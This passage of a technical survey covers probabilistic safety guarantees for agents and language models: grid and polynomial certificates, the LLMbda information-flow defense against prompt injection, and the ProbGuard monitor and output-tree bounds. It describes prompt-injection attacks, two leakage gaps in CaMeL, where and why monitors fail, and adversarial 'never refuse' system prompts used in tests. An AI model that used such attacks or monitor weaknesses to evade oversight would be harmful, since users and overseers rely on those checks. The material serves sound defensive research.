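| 4 | 61,228 | 71 minutes | not run |
| 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours | not run |

On the pendulum, the new method took 423 seconds, compared with 129 for the old one. Each extra dimension multiplied the time by a factor between 7 and 46. Even at the smallest factor, a problem with ten dimensions would take more than 40 years on the same computer.

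A few dimensions can be enough to prove a bound for a policy that controls a real machine. Kong and colleagues trained a policy to take NASA's XV-15, an aircraft with tilting rotors, from near-hover to forward flight. They described the aircraft's motion with three variables and, in about 23 hours, proved that the policy succeeds with a probability of at least 95%. In simulation, it succeeded every time.

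For ten dimensions, Kong and colleagues check a million sampled states instead of whole cells, which takes about 94 seconds. With confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹, the conditions on V then hold everywhere except in a region with at most 0.013% of the sampling probability. The system could still drift into that region, where nothing limits how V behaves. They acknowledge that the bound on the probability of failure follows only if the conditions hold there too.

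Another way to avoid cells is to make V a polynomial and prove that an expression is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2026) does this with more general conditions that include those from 2022 as a special case. The amount of computation grows with the cube of the number of terms in the polynomial. At degree four, there are 15 possible terms for two dimensions, 126 for five and 1,001 for ten, which grows far more slowly than a grid does. However, the environment's equations and the policy must also be polynomials, so a neural policy would need a polynomial approximation with a proven limit on its error.

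### Planning policies with too many states to list

In planning problems the state consists of whole numbers, such as the positions of blocks on a table. There are finitely many states, but often far too many to list. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) groups states by the answers to yes-or-no questions about them, such as whether x + y is at most 1. At first the only question is whether a state is unsafe.

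A solver designed for neural networks then works out which groups can lead to which. One group can lead to another if, in at least one of its states, the policy's chosen action can move the system into the other group. The resulting model allows everything the real system can do and usually more, so its highest probability of reaching an unsafe group is an upper bound on the real risk. When an action has several possible effects with unknown probabilities, the calculation assumes the worst one.

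If the bound is too high, the algorithm checks whether the danger is real. Suppose a group contains two states, and the policy makes a risky move only in the one that no run reaches. The model wrongly lets a run enter the group at the harmless state and leave it from the risky one. The algorithm adds a question that separates the two states, then recalculates the bound. If the dangerous paths are real and can all begin in the same starting state, their total probability is a lower bound on the risk from the worst starting state.

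Vinzent and colleagues tested the method on 32 combinations of policies and planning problems, with limits of 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory. In the block problems, blocks may drop onto the table at random, and a state is unsafe if too many are lying there. The transport problem involves a truck that may drop packages when it carries more than one. The policies have two hidden layers of 16 to 64 neurons. Some typical results are:

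| Problem | Neurons per layer | Proved range for the risk | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 16 | 0.37 to 0.41 | 18 seconds |
| 4 blocks | 64 | 0.17 to 0.19 | 2.1 hours |
| 6 blocks | 32 | 0.27 to 0.30 | 4.0 hours |
| 8 blocks | 32 | 0.95 to 1 | 8.7 hours |
| Transport | 16 | 0.1 to 1 | hit the limit |

Sixteen of the 32 analyses finished. Ten of them showed that the policy reaches an unsafe state with probability at least 0.95, and the lowest upper bound on this probability for any policy was 0.19. High risks are expected because Vinzent and colleagues deliberately made chance events dangerous in these problems. But the method has not yet proved that a policy's risk is low enough to accept in practice.

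Vinzent and colleagues also translated the policies into the input languages of five standard probabilistic model checkers, including PRISM and Storm. All but one attempt ran out of time or memory. In the exception, Storm took 180 seconds to solve a problem that the new method solved in under 80. These policies choose their actions without randomness. According to Vinzent and colleagues, existing proofs for neural policies that choose at random cover only a fixed number of steps and only actions whose effects are certain.

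### A language model that picks the actions

*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) uses a language model as the policy in a known Markov decision process. A program describes the current state in a prompt, gets an action from the model, and adds the states that action can lead to. It repeats this for each new state until no more appear. This produces a Markov chain containing only the states that the language model's choices can reach, and the model checker Storm computes the exact probability of a bad outcome in that chain. The method doesn't analyze the network, so the language model's size affects only the time per answer.

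In one environment, the agent must cross a frozen lake of 4 × 4 squares with four holes. It moves in the direction it chooses only a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways. Four of the five models fell in with probabilities between 0.96 and 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a small network trained by reinforcement learning. The fifth, Mistral 7B, had a probability of exactly 0, but its choices could reach only four states. Any route to the goal covers at least seven squares, so it could never reach the goal.

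In a simplified stock market, Llama 3.2 3B went bankrupt with probability 0.15 and three other models with probability 0. The Llama analysis covered 691 states, the most in the study, and took 11 minutes. DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, which reasons at length before answering, took over four hours for the 17 states of the frozen lake and exceeded the five-hour limit on the stock market. These models were small even in 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the method needs at least one answer per reachable state from any model.

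The results are exact only for a restricted version of each model, because Gross and colleagues fixed the random seed so that the same prompt always produced the same answer. Suppose a model would normally pick the safe action in some state with probability 0.9 and a risky one otherwise. With a fixed seed, the program records only one answer, probably the safe one. The computed risk then leaves out the 10% chance that the model picks the risky action in ordinary use, where the seed isn't fixed.

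In principle, this is easy to fix by giving the Markov chain both actions with their probabilities. The software that Gross and colleagues used to run the models did not provide token probabilities, but a forward pass computes them. The fix would work best for one-word answers, because if a model reasons first, the probability of an action is a sum over all the reasoning that could lead to it.

The prompts also contained only the current state, which made the policy memoryless. An ordinary agent's prompt includes what has happened so far, so the 17 states of the frozen lake would become a tree of possible histories, which can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

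### What open-ended agents lack

All these proofs start from an exactly defined unsafe set, such as a range of angles or a number of blocks on a table. For an agent with access to files, some harms can be defined just as clearly, such as the loss of a listed file. Harms like misleading a customer cannot, and the unsafe set for them is whatever an oracle flags.

The proofs also require a list of each action's possible outcomes and their probabilities. This could be feasible for a sandbox with a few simple tools, since its designers can write down what every command does. It isn't feasible for an agent that emails people, because nobody knows the probabilities of their replies, and assuming the worst possible replies may again raise the bound to 1.

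The number of dimensions is the hardest limit to get around. Verification took 32 hours for five dimensions, while a language model represents each token internally as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Dividing each of 1,000 dimensions into just two parts would give about 10^301 cells. Using the text itself as the state doesn't help, because the grid method relies on neighboring states behaving alike, and adding the word "not" to an instruction barely changes the text but can reverse what the agent should do.

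## Choosing what stands in for the language model in a proof

A proof about an agent has to put something simpler in the place of its language model, because nobody can reason exactly about billions of learned numbers. Suppose an agent pays a small firm's bills through software that allows at most three payments a day of at most 100 dollars each. The expected daily loss from payments to the wrong person depends on what replaces the model:

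| What replaces the model | Expected daily loss | What would make the figure wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A worst-case choice: the model may output anything | At most 300 dollars | A way to pay that bypasses the software |
| A measured error rate: at most 1% of payments go to the wrong person | At most 3 dollars | Real invoices that are harder than the test invoices |
| A Markov chain learned from logs, in which the agent makes 1.2 payments a day on average and 1% go wrong | About 1.20 dollars | Behavior that depends on something the chain's states leave out |

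Each row assumes more than the one above it and gives a lower figure. The 1.20 dollars is an estimate and not a bound. (For short responses, one can also work with the token probabilities that the model itself computes.)

### The model may output anything

The figure of 300 dollars comes from treating every output of the model as a worst-case choice. The proof then concerns only the ordinary code around the model, and it remains valid if someone replaces the model or an attacker takes control of it. Dantas and colleagues describe a system, AgentVerify, that takes this approach to rules about an agent's memory, its tools and the points where a human must approve an action.

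The same approach can protect against prompt injection, in which an agent obeys instructions hidden in text that it was only supposed to read. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) introduces the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents. Its values can carry labels that mark them as untrusted, secret or both. Anything computed from an untrusted value is also untrusted, including a conversation that contains the value, the model's replies in that conversation, and the results of any code in those replies. A tool for sending money can check the labels and refuse an account number that came from an email.

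The proof establishes a property called noninterference, which compares two runs of an agent that differ only in their untrusted inputs, such as an ordinary email and a malicious one. If the agent always finishes, all results without the untrusted label have exactly the same probability distribution in both runs. The proof is in Lean and covers every agent that can be written in the basic language, including agents that write and run their own code.

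The proof doesn't depend on how likely any reply is. Suppose the agent asks the model whom to pay, in a conversation that contains only trusted data, and the model answers "Ann" with some unknown probability r. The malicious email isn't in that conversation, so r is the same in both runs, whatever its value. To extend this to whole programs, Garby and colleagues define a simplified way of running an agent, which replaces untrusted computations with a dummy value. Each trusted result is at least as likely in the simplified run as in the real one. The simplified run doesn't use the untrusted data, so it is the same for both emails. If both real runs always finish, the probabilities of each run's trusted results add up to 1, so they must equal those of the simplified run and therefore each other.

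Some agents don't always finish, for instance because a label check stops them. An attack on such an agent can raise the probability of a trusted result, but by no more than the probability that the agent fails to finish without the attack.

In the guarantee for the mailbox agent, the bound had to hold for the worst email an attacker could write. If the harmful action requires trusted inputs and the agent always finishes, noninterference ensures that the worst email is no worse than a blank one. It does not bound the harm with a blank email. An agent that pays the wrong person 1% of the time when nobody is attacking it will still do so, and the theorem would still hold if the rate were 100%. Every proof that lets the model output anything has this limitation, because the possible outputs include the most harmful sequence of permitted actions. The only way to lower the bound is to permit less.

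Such a proof fails if the real software behaves differently from the software in the proof. Garby and colleagues found two such gaps in CaMeL, an earlier defense against prompt injection. CaMeL updates a variable's label only if the program runs the line that changes the variable. A program can therefore set a public variable to "rich" in advance and change it only if the account balance is low. If the balance is high, that line never runs, so the variable stays public and reveals that the balance is high. CaMeL also restarts blocked programs from a loop that carries no labels. An attacker can learn one bit from each restart, and eventually the whole secret.

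In LLMbda, the Lean proofs apply directly to the program that calls the model, which rules out such gaps inside that program. People still have to label the sources correctly and put checks in the sensitive tools. The theorem also assumes that a reply depends only on the conversation sent to the model, which would be false if the provider carried memories over from other conversations.

Garby and colleagues tested an agent written in the language on simulated banking tasks, and only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both cases, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Such tasks require the agent to act on untrusted text, so the language has a command, *endorse*, that relabels a value as trusted. Without this command the attack fails, but so do some legitimate tasks. With the model Qwen3.7-plus, the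 agent completed 36 of 48 tasks with the command and 30 without it.

### The model fails at a measured rate

To prove that expected harm is lower than the worst harm the permissions allow, we have to assume something about how the model behaves. The simplest assumption is an upper limit on the probability that a call goes wrong, as in the example where the agent proposes a harmful tool call with probability 0.02 and the filter misses one with probability 0.1.

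Tests can supply both figures. If none of 183 test proposals includes a harmful call, 0.02 is a 97.5% upper confidence bound on the probability that a proposal includes one. If the filter catches all 36 harmful calls in a test, 0.1 is a 97.5% upper confidence bound on the probability that it misses one. Each bound has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so both are correct with at least 95% confidence. The resulting bound on expected harm, 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002, therefore holds with at least 95% confidence rather than certainty, even if a computer has checked every other step of the proof.

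The filter is hard to test because the 0.1 has to apply to the harmful calls that this agent proposes, and the agent rarely proposes any. Testers will usually write their own, which may be easier to catch. An attacker can also keep trying until some call gets past the filter, so a rate measured on ordinary requests is weak evidence of how the filter performs under attack.

A measured rate is also an average over many situations, which is enough for some proofs but not others. Bounding the harm from an agent capped at 50 steps by adding up the risks requires only the average risk at each step. An invariant that relies on how often the agent finishes requires limits that hold after every possible history, which an average can't establish.

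Unlike a worst-case assumption, a rate is easy to check against experience. If the true rate were 0.02, 200 independent calls would produce ten or more harmful proposals less than 1% of the time, so an operator who saw that many should stop relying on the proof.

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) uses failure rates of this kind to enforce security rules. One example is a detector of personal information that may fail each time the agent calls it. The paper uses such rates to compute an upper bound on the probability that the agent breaks a rule, and the bound holds even if the detectors tend to fail together.

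### ProbGuard's learned Markov chain

A single failure rate treats every call alike, but an agent that has just left the kitchen with the stove on is in more danger than one that is setting the table. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, describe a monitor that learns such differences from recorded runs. One of their rules is that a household robot must not stay out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. ProbGuard turns the rule into a running estimate of risk as follows:

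1. An expert writes yes-or-no questions, called predicates: is the stove on, is the robot in the kitchen, and has it been away for ten minutes?
2. The answers define an abstract state. Three questions give at most eight states, and the expert rules out impossible states and transitions.
3. The software counts how often each state follows each other state in the recorded runs. In the stove example, 31 of 184 transitions from "stove off, robot in the kitchen" lead to a state with the stove on, which gives a probability of about 0.17.
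4. Smoothing adds 1 to the count of every permitted transition, so that a transition nobody has seen doesn't count as impossible. If a state has three permitted successors and ten recorded visits, none of which led to the unsafe state, the probability of moving there becomes (0 + 1)/(10 + 3), or about 0.08.
5. The model checker PRISM computes P=? [ G ¬unsafe ], the probability that the run stays safe forever from the current state.
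6. If this probability is below a chosen threshold, the monitor halts the robot or adds a warning to the language model's prompt. For example, 0.86 would trigger a warning at a threshold of 0.9.

PRISM needs to do the calculation only once per state. After that, the monitor looks up the answer, which takes less than 50 milliseconds with 32 states.

### Safer households and early warnings on the road

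Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, at temperature 0.

| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Halts below 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Halts below 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Halts below 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warns the model below 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Halting runs at random until only 10.42% of tasks were completed would have left about 7% of runs unsafe, so the monitor does pick out dangerous runs. But a robot that completes one task in ten is of little use. Warning the model looks like a better compromise because it removed about two thirds of the unsafe runs and kept four fifths of the completed tasks.

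The computed probabilities may still understate the risk. At the strictest setting, the monitor let about 13% of runs finish, assuming that each of those either ended unsafely or completed the task, as every run did without the monitor. A fifth of the runs that finished were unsafe. If the probabilities were exact, that share would be at most 10% on average, because the monitor halts a run once its computed risk exceeds 10%. The excess could be due to chance, since the percentages are consistent with as few as 5 unsafe runs out of 25.

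The second test used Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. ProbGuard had to predict traffic violations and collisions in seven simulated scenarios.

| Threshold | Warning before the violation | False alarms on safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 to 15.84 seconds | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 to 23.02 seconds | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 to 38.66 seconds | 100% |

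The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, comes from a setting that also raised an alarm on every safe run, so it is useless in practice. The results at 0.3 are more impressive, with more than six seconds of warning and no false alarms in four scenarios, though the other three had less than one second of warning.

### What thirty runs can support

ProbGuard learned each chain from only 30 recorded runs. Thirty runs without a failure would put the probability of failure below 9.5% with 95% confidence, and most safety claims need a far lower bound.

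Wang and colleagues also give a formula for how many runs would certify a chain. They ask for an error of at most ε = 0.1 in the computed probability with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), which would take between 530 and 100,000 runs for the household chains. They say they were testing whether the monitor is useful with little data, not certifying it. The measured drop in unsafe runs doesn't depend on the certificate, but the monitor's individual probabilities are only estimates.

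The requirement varies so much because the chains have different conditioning numbers. A chain's conditioning number is an upper limit on how much it can magnify an error in one transition probability when computing the final answer. It was between 1 and 481 for the household chains and between 10⁷ and 10⁸ for driving.

A small error in a chain's transition probabilities can cause a much larger error in the computed risk. In a simple example, a car crashes with probability 10⁻⁵ in every tenth of a second, arrives safely with probability 10⁻⁵, and otherwise stays in the same abstract state. It therefore crashes on half of its journeys. Underestimating the crash probability per step by 10⁻⁵ makes the computed risk for the whole journey zero instead of one half, an error 50,000 times larger. In Apollo's chains, the car also stays in the same state over 99.9% of the time and has probabilities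 below 10⁻⁵ of moving to another.

The required number of observations grows with the square of the conditioning number. A conditioning number of 10⁷ therefore multiplies it by 10¹⁴, requiring more observations than any test program could collect. For driving, Wang and colleagues use the observed frequencies without smoothing, which reduces the requirement to between 185 and 1,016 runs. But the guarantee then covers only the property that the monitor checks, and any transition missing from the recordings counts as impossible.

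Even a certified chain would be too imprecise for most harm bounds. If its error can be as large as 0.1, a computed risk of 0.01 proves only that the true risk is at most 0.11. Reducing the error to 0.001 could require about 10,000 times as much data.

### When the past matters

All of these sample sizes assume that the agent is a Markov chain on the chosen states, meaning its next state depends only on its current one. But Wang and colleagues describe an agent's actions as depending on the history of the interaction, and a language model reads the whole conversation. They acknowledge that the certificate doesn't cover errors from an abstraction that leaves out something important.

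Suppose a robot has left the kitchen with the stove on. In nine cases out of ten, it has gone to fetch an ingredient and always returns in time. In the tenth, someone has interrupted it with another job, and it forgets the stove half of the time. None of the predicates records the interruption, so the learned chain assigns every robot in this state a risk of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and a monitor with a threshold of 0.9 does nothing. The true risk for an interrupted robot is 0.5. More recordings would only make the estimate of 0.05 more precise.

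The figure of 0.05 is still right as an average. More generally, suppose all recorded runs start in the same state and continue until they end or become unsafe. A chain built from plain frequencies gives a risk for the whole run that exactly equals the share of recorded runs that became unsafe, even if the agent is not a Markov chain. The two are equal because the recorded runs enter each intermediate state as often as they leave it, and the chain reproduces those counts. The chain therefore adds nothing to counting failures when the goal is a bound on whole runs. It is useful for predictions partway through a run and for questions about runs unlike the recorded ones, but both uses depend on the Markov assumption.

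Runs longer than the recordings are an important case. Suppose again that an agent's risk at step n is 0.001n, and that every recording stops after ten steps. A chain with a single "running" state, fitted to these recordings, has an average risk of about 0.0055 per step. For a run of 50 steps, it gives a 24% probability of harm, but the true probability is 73%.

The remedy is to put the relevant part of the past into the state. For example, if a traffic law requires a car to stop within 100 control cycles of seeing a yellow light, ProbGuard includes a countdown from 100 in the state. A predicate for interruptions would do the same for the robot, if someone thought to include it. However, each new predicate can double the number of states, which leaves fewer observations of each. If the state included the whole conversation, hardly any state would occur twice, so probabilities could not be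 estimated by counting.

The monitor can also make its own chain out of date. The recordings come from an agent that received no warnings, and a warning in the prompt is meant to change what the agent does next, so after the first warning the chain no longer describes the agent's behavior. The household results suggest that the change is usually for the better, but the certificate doesn't cover it.

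### Learning the model while the agent runs

*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) proposes learning the stand-in model while the agent is in use. AgentGuard records each tool call, updates a Markov decision process from the observed frequencies, and uses the model checker Storm to recompute the probabilities of success and failure. The paper's example is RepairAgent, a language-model agent that fixes software bugs. In the learned model, after RepairAgent forms a hypothesis about a bug, it searches the code with probability 0.75 and looks for similar function calls with probability 0.25. If the chance of a successful repair drops too low, an operator can step in.

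Continual updating lets the model follow an agent whose behavior changes, although its early estimates rest on very few observations. AgentGuard is a proof of concept, and Koohestani reports no measurements of its predictive accuracy. Developers also have to define the model's states by hand.

*TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up system, tries to automate that step. It builds a decision tree from an agent's logs, choosing the questions that best predict which tool the agent will call next. In a test on a simple agent that reads and writes files, with 1,000 normal runs and 1,000 with deliberate anomalies, it detected unusually long or short runs and unusual ratios of reading to writing, but the ratio check also produced many false alarms. Koohestani and colleagues think some of the learned states group together behavior that differs. They plan to split such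 states automatically but have not built that part yet. The questions that best predict the next tool also may not be the ones that matter for harm. For example, an interruption might affect whether the robot remembers the stove afterwards without changing which tool it uses next.

TriCEGAR computes the lowest probability of failure over all the ways the agent could choose its tools. If this probability is high, there is good reason to intervene, because the agent is likely to fail whichever tools it chooses. But a harm bound needs the highest probability. Storm can also compute the highest, but TriCEGAR treats unobserved transitions as impossible, so even that value could be too low.

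Few researchers have worked on probabilistic guarantees for agents. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behavior in language-model agents, and only ProbGuard had a probabilistic basis. Thirteen of the studies used temporal logic, mostly to state rules that every run must obey. The reviewers consider such rules a poor match for systems that behave randomly, and they list probabilistic specification among ten open problems.

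There are somewhat more probabilistic studies than the original search found, since it missed AgentGuard and predated the work of Solko-Breslin and colleagues. The preference for strict rules is also partly reasonable. If software can enforce a rule on every run, as with the limit of three payments a day, nobody needs to know how often the model would have broken it. Probabilities are needed for harms, such as an ordinary payment to the wrong person, that no such rule can prevent without also blocking useful work.

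## Bounding a language model's responses by searching its output tree

If a response is short enough, a proof can use the language model's own probabilities without a stand-in. The possible responses to a prompt form a tree. The root is the empty response, and each step down adds one token, until the model draws the end token or reaches the length limit. The probability of a partial or whole response is the product of the token probabilities along its path.

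Expanding a partial response takes one forward pass and divides the response's probability among its continuations, so the probabilities of the leaves in a partly explored tree still add up to 1. Let H be the total probability of the complete responses that the oracle has judged harmful, S the total for those it has judged harmless, and U = 1 − H − S the unresolved mass. The true probability of harm is at least H and at most H + U, which it would reach if every unresolved response turned out to be harmful.

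Suppose a mail agent answers with a two-token command, and the oracle flags "delete all" and "empty inbox". A forward pass on the empty response gives "archive" a probability of 0.70, "delete" 0.20 and "empty" 0.04, while 6,000 other tokens share the remaining 0.06. The next token is "all" with probability 0.15 after "delete", and "inbox" with probability 0.5 after "empty".

| Forward passes | Text just expanded | Harmful | Harmless | Unresolved | Bounds on harm |
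|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (empty response) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | archive | 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 to 0.30 |
| 3 | delete | 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.03 to 0.13 |
| 4 | empty | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 0.05 to 0.11 |

The first four forward passes narrowed the range considerably, but each of the other 6,000 tokens needs its own pass, which narrows the range by only 0.00001 on average.

Finding two harmful responses was enough to prove the lower bound of 0.05. Upper bounds are much harder to prove. To show that the probability of harm is at most 10⁻⁶, a search has to classify at least 99.9999% of the probability as harmless. The oracle can make this difference larger. If it checks for forbidden words, the search can count a whole branch as harmful once one appears, but it has to follow a harmless beginning to the end because a forbidden word could still appear.

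This accounting is older than language models. Sankaranarayanan, Chakarov and Gulwani used it in *Static Analysis for Probabilistic Programs* (2013) for programs that handle uncertain data, such as robot arm controllers. They analyzed finitely many paths through a program and added a term for the paths they didn't cover. *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2022) applied a similar search to neural networks. At each step, the search keeps the smallest set of partial sequences whose total probability exceeds a chosen level, which can be every candidate if the probability is spread thinly. A theorem in *On the Efficient Marginalization of Probabilistic Sequence Models* (2024) limits the error of the resulting lower bound to one minus the search's coverage.

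### What LLMCHECKER leaves out

LLMCHECKER, the tool from *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, turns part of the tree into a Markov chain. To keep the chain small, it keeps only the most probable tokens at each step, stopping when their total probability reaches α or their number reaches k. It assigns the remaining probability to a placeholder state, where the run ends. Every other state records the step, an identification number and the score of its text. The model checker Storm then computes quantities such as P=? [ F gender > 0 ], the probability that male terms outnumber female ones at some point in the text.

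The cut-offs are reasonable because a few tokens usually hold most of the probability. On 153 prompts, the three likeliest tokens together had a probability above 90% on average for Google's Gemma models. Even so, the trees grow quickly. For the opening "The player won because", with α = 0.8, k = 15 and only five new tokens, the chain for Mistral-7B had 255,085 states. Encoding it took 6.4 hours and building and checking it took another 7, and the answer was 0.0365. (For a tree, simply adding up the flagged branches would give the same answer almost at once. Storm is more useful for queries about the order of events.)

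For Llama-2-7b, the same query returned 0.0003. This figure is exact for the process with cut-offs but only a lower bound for the model itself, because it leaves out the placeholder state. The queries for male and for female terms both returned values near zero, so the placeholder evidently satisfies neither.

The tool can leave out most of the probability. If each step keeps 0.8 of it, five steps keep 0.8⁵ = 0.33, and the other 0.67 ends up in the placeholder. Steps that overshoot 0.8 leave out less, but steps where fifteen tokens don't reach 0.8 leave out more. Such shortfalls were probably common, because the size of Llama's chain implies that the tool kept about eleven tokens per step on average. The proof therefore places the probability between 0.0003 and a figure that could be 0.67 or higher.

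A query for something desirable can mislead in the opposite direction. With α = 0.6 and k = 3 over ten tokens, LLMCHECKER computed a probability of 0.0158 that Gemma-2B's continuation of "Our story" always stays above a set readability score. Keeping exactly 0.6 of the probability at each step would leave only 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006 after ten tokens, so the result was almost certain to be low, however readable the text.

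The chain already contains the missing probability, so a sound upper bound would take only one more query, for the probability of reaching either a flagged state or the placeholder.

### Proving that harm is possible

Nazeri and colleagues search only for harmful branches. They collect examples of harmful and harmless responses and find a direction in the model's internal activations that separates the two groups. The search then favors partial responses that are fairly probable and well aligned with this direction, and adds up the probabilities of the branches that the oracle flags. The direction isn't guaranteed to be a good guide. If it is a poor one, the search finds fewer harmful branches, but the sum is still a lower bound because the probability of each branch found is exact.

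Seven experiments were run on three models, with a budget of 1,000 generated tokens for each setting. The positive bounds ranged from 8 × 10⁻⁴⁰ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, and in two settings the search found nothing. In one experiment, the search found an opening token that ordinary sampling would almost never have drawn, and after it the model gave a flagged answer.

A positive lower bound is unsurprising. Unless the sampling settings exclude some tokens, a language model gives every token a nonzero probability, so every text within the length limit is possible. The bound's significance depends on its size. A lower bound of 0.01 would be enough to reject a model for many uses, while one of 8 × 10⁻⁴⁰ is negligible in practice.

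A tiny lower bound also doesn't show that the true probability of harm is tiny. In one test, Nazeri and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B for software to hack a neighbor's Wi-Fi. At temperature 1.0, with each token drawn from the twenty most probable, 10% of the sampled responses were harmful, and the Clopper–Pearson lower bound was 0.027. The sound lower bound was only 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁶. The method can therefore never prove a model safe, though it can prove one unsafe if it finds enough harmful probability.

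Tree search gives much better lower bounds when a few texts hold most of the relevant probability, as when a model has memorized a passage. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) measures the probability that a model reproduces a passage from its training data, allowing for a few changed tokens. A 50-token passage has over 10¹² variants with at most two substitutions if the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, which is too many to check individually.

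The search starts from the words before the passage and keeps the twenty most probable partial texts at each step. It then adds up the probabilities of the final candidates close enough to the original, which gives a lower bound on the probability that the model produces a close version. For a sentence from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B had a probability of 0.143 of producing the exact continuation, and three close versions together had a probability of 0.358. For another passage and model, the lower bound was about 0.01, which was 89% of the estimate from 10,000 samples. The search took about as much compute as twenty samples, whereas reliably estimating a probability of 0.001 by sampling would take roughly 100,000 samples.

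This works because memorized text has an unusually high probability, so the search keeps it in each round of selection. Cooper and colleagues also know exactly which passage they are looking for. A harmful answer to an ordinary question usually has neither advantage, since its probability may be spread over thousands of wordings. Even for memorized text, the result is only a lower bound.

### How BEAVER gets a bound from both sides

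BEAVER tracks all three totals, H, S and U. At each step, it takes the unresolved text with the highest probability. If the text is incomplete, BEAVER expands it with a forward pass. If the text is complete, BEAVER classifies it with the oracle, which needs no forward pass. The bounds are sound after every step, so a user can stop at any time.

Vocabularies are too large for the search to store every continuation, so BEAVER also has cut-offs. In the main experiments, it kept at most 500 tokens per step and dropped the least likely tokens, which made up about 1% of the probability. Unlike LLMCHECKER, it counts the dropped probability as unresolved, so the upper bound remains sound.

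The search ends when no unresolved text has a probability above a chosen tolerance ε. *BEAVER* proves that, among searches that start from the empty response and expand one text per forward pass, always expanding the most probable text reaches this point in the fewest passes. A text is never more probable than its beginning, so if a text is above ε, all of its beginnings are too. Every search must therefore expand all the incomplete texts above ε, and always taking the most probable text expands only those. There are fewer than 1/ε such texts of any given length, so with ε = 0.001 and a limit of 32 tokens, the search takes fewer than 32,000 passes.

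The theorem is about the most probable unresolved text, but a harm bound depends on the total probability of all unresolved texts. In the paper's example, a model writes commands for a computer and the tolerance is 0.08. The search stops after eight forward passes, when every unresolved text has a probability of 0.06 or less. Together these texts have a probability of 0.33, and the probability of a dangerous command lies between 0.09 and 0.42.

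Expanding the most probable text first also does not always reduce the total unresolved probability fastest. Suppose one text with probability 0.3 can continue in thousands of ways, while another with probability 0.2 is certain to end at the next token. BEAVER expands the first and resolves almost nothing, whereas expanding the second would have resolved 0.2. This can't be known before expanding the texts, so starting with the most probable one is still a sensible default.

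### Results on three tasks

*BEAVER* reports tests on five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. In the privacy task, a violation is any response that contains one of 3,294 email addresses from the leaked Enron archive. In the code task, the model completes a C or C++ file from just before a line known to be insecure, and pattern-matching rules check for insecure code. In the toxicity task, the model continues an offensive sentence, and a trained classifier scores the result. Every request includes an adversarial system prompt, such as an instruction never to refuse.

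A prompt counts as risky if the search proves that the probability of a violation is above 10%, and as safe if it proves that the probability is at most 10%. If it proves neither, the prompt counts as open. The table totals the results for all five models, with 300 prompts per model.

| Task | Token limit | Risky | Safe | Open | Forward passes per prompt | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
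| Privacy | 16 | 768 | 641 | 91 | 19 | 3.5 seconds |
| Insecure code | 32 | 592 | 214 | 694 | 1,139 | 133 seconds |
| Toxicity | 32 | 969 | 218 | 313 | 538 | 123 seconds |

These are strong results for finding risk. BEAVER proved Llama-3.3-70B risky on 279 of 300 toxicity prompts. With 32 searches running at once, all 300 prompts for a model took under 25 minutes on one or two processors. *BEAVER* also compares the method with a faster implementation of the search by Nazeri and colleagues, giving both the same budget for each prompt. Of 50 toxicity prompts for Gemma-3-12B, BEAVER proved 47 risky, while the other search proved 20 risky.

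The main comparison is with a sampling verifier, which also gives sound bounds. It draws whole responses and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. BEAVER proved 1.2 times as many prompts risky on the code task and 7.6 times as many on toxicity, with fewer forward passes on both. Sampling accumulates probability slowly because each sample requires generating a full response, and repeated responses add nothing to the total.

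However, people who sample responses usually accept a confidence bound, which takes far less computation at a threshold of 10%. If 29 sampled responses contain no violation, the probability of a violation is below 10% with 95% confidence. At 32 tokens each, those responses take 928 forward passes, fewer than BEAVER's average on the code task, where it left almost half of the prompts undecided. For a prompt whose responses are nearly all harmless, the search therefore gives a bound that is certain, but it doesn't save computation.

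### From 10% to one in a million

A "safe" prompt in these experiments can still produce a violation one time in ten. That would be unacceptable for most products, and a target of 10⁻⁶ is 100,000 times stricter. Meeting that target would require an unresolved mass of 10⁻⁶ or less, but on the toxicity task it averaged 0.27 across the five models.

A smaller tolerance helps, but slowly. For Qwen3-4B, the smallest of the five models, *BEAVER* gives these averages:

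| Tolerance | Unresolved, code | Forward passes, code | Unresolved, toxicity | Forward passes, toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.393 | 219 | 0.268 | 82 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.247 | 1,161 | 0.224 | 561 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.153 | 6,126 | 0.178 | 4,068 |

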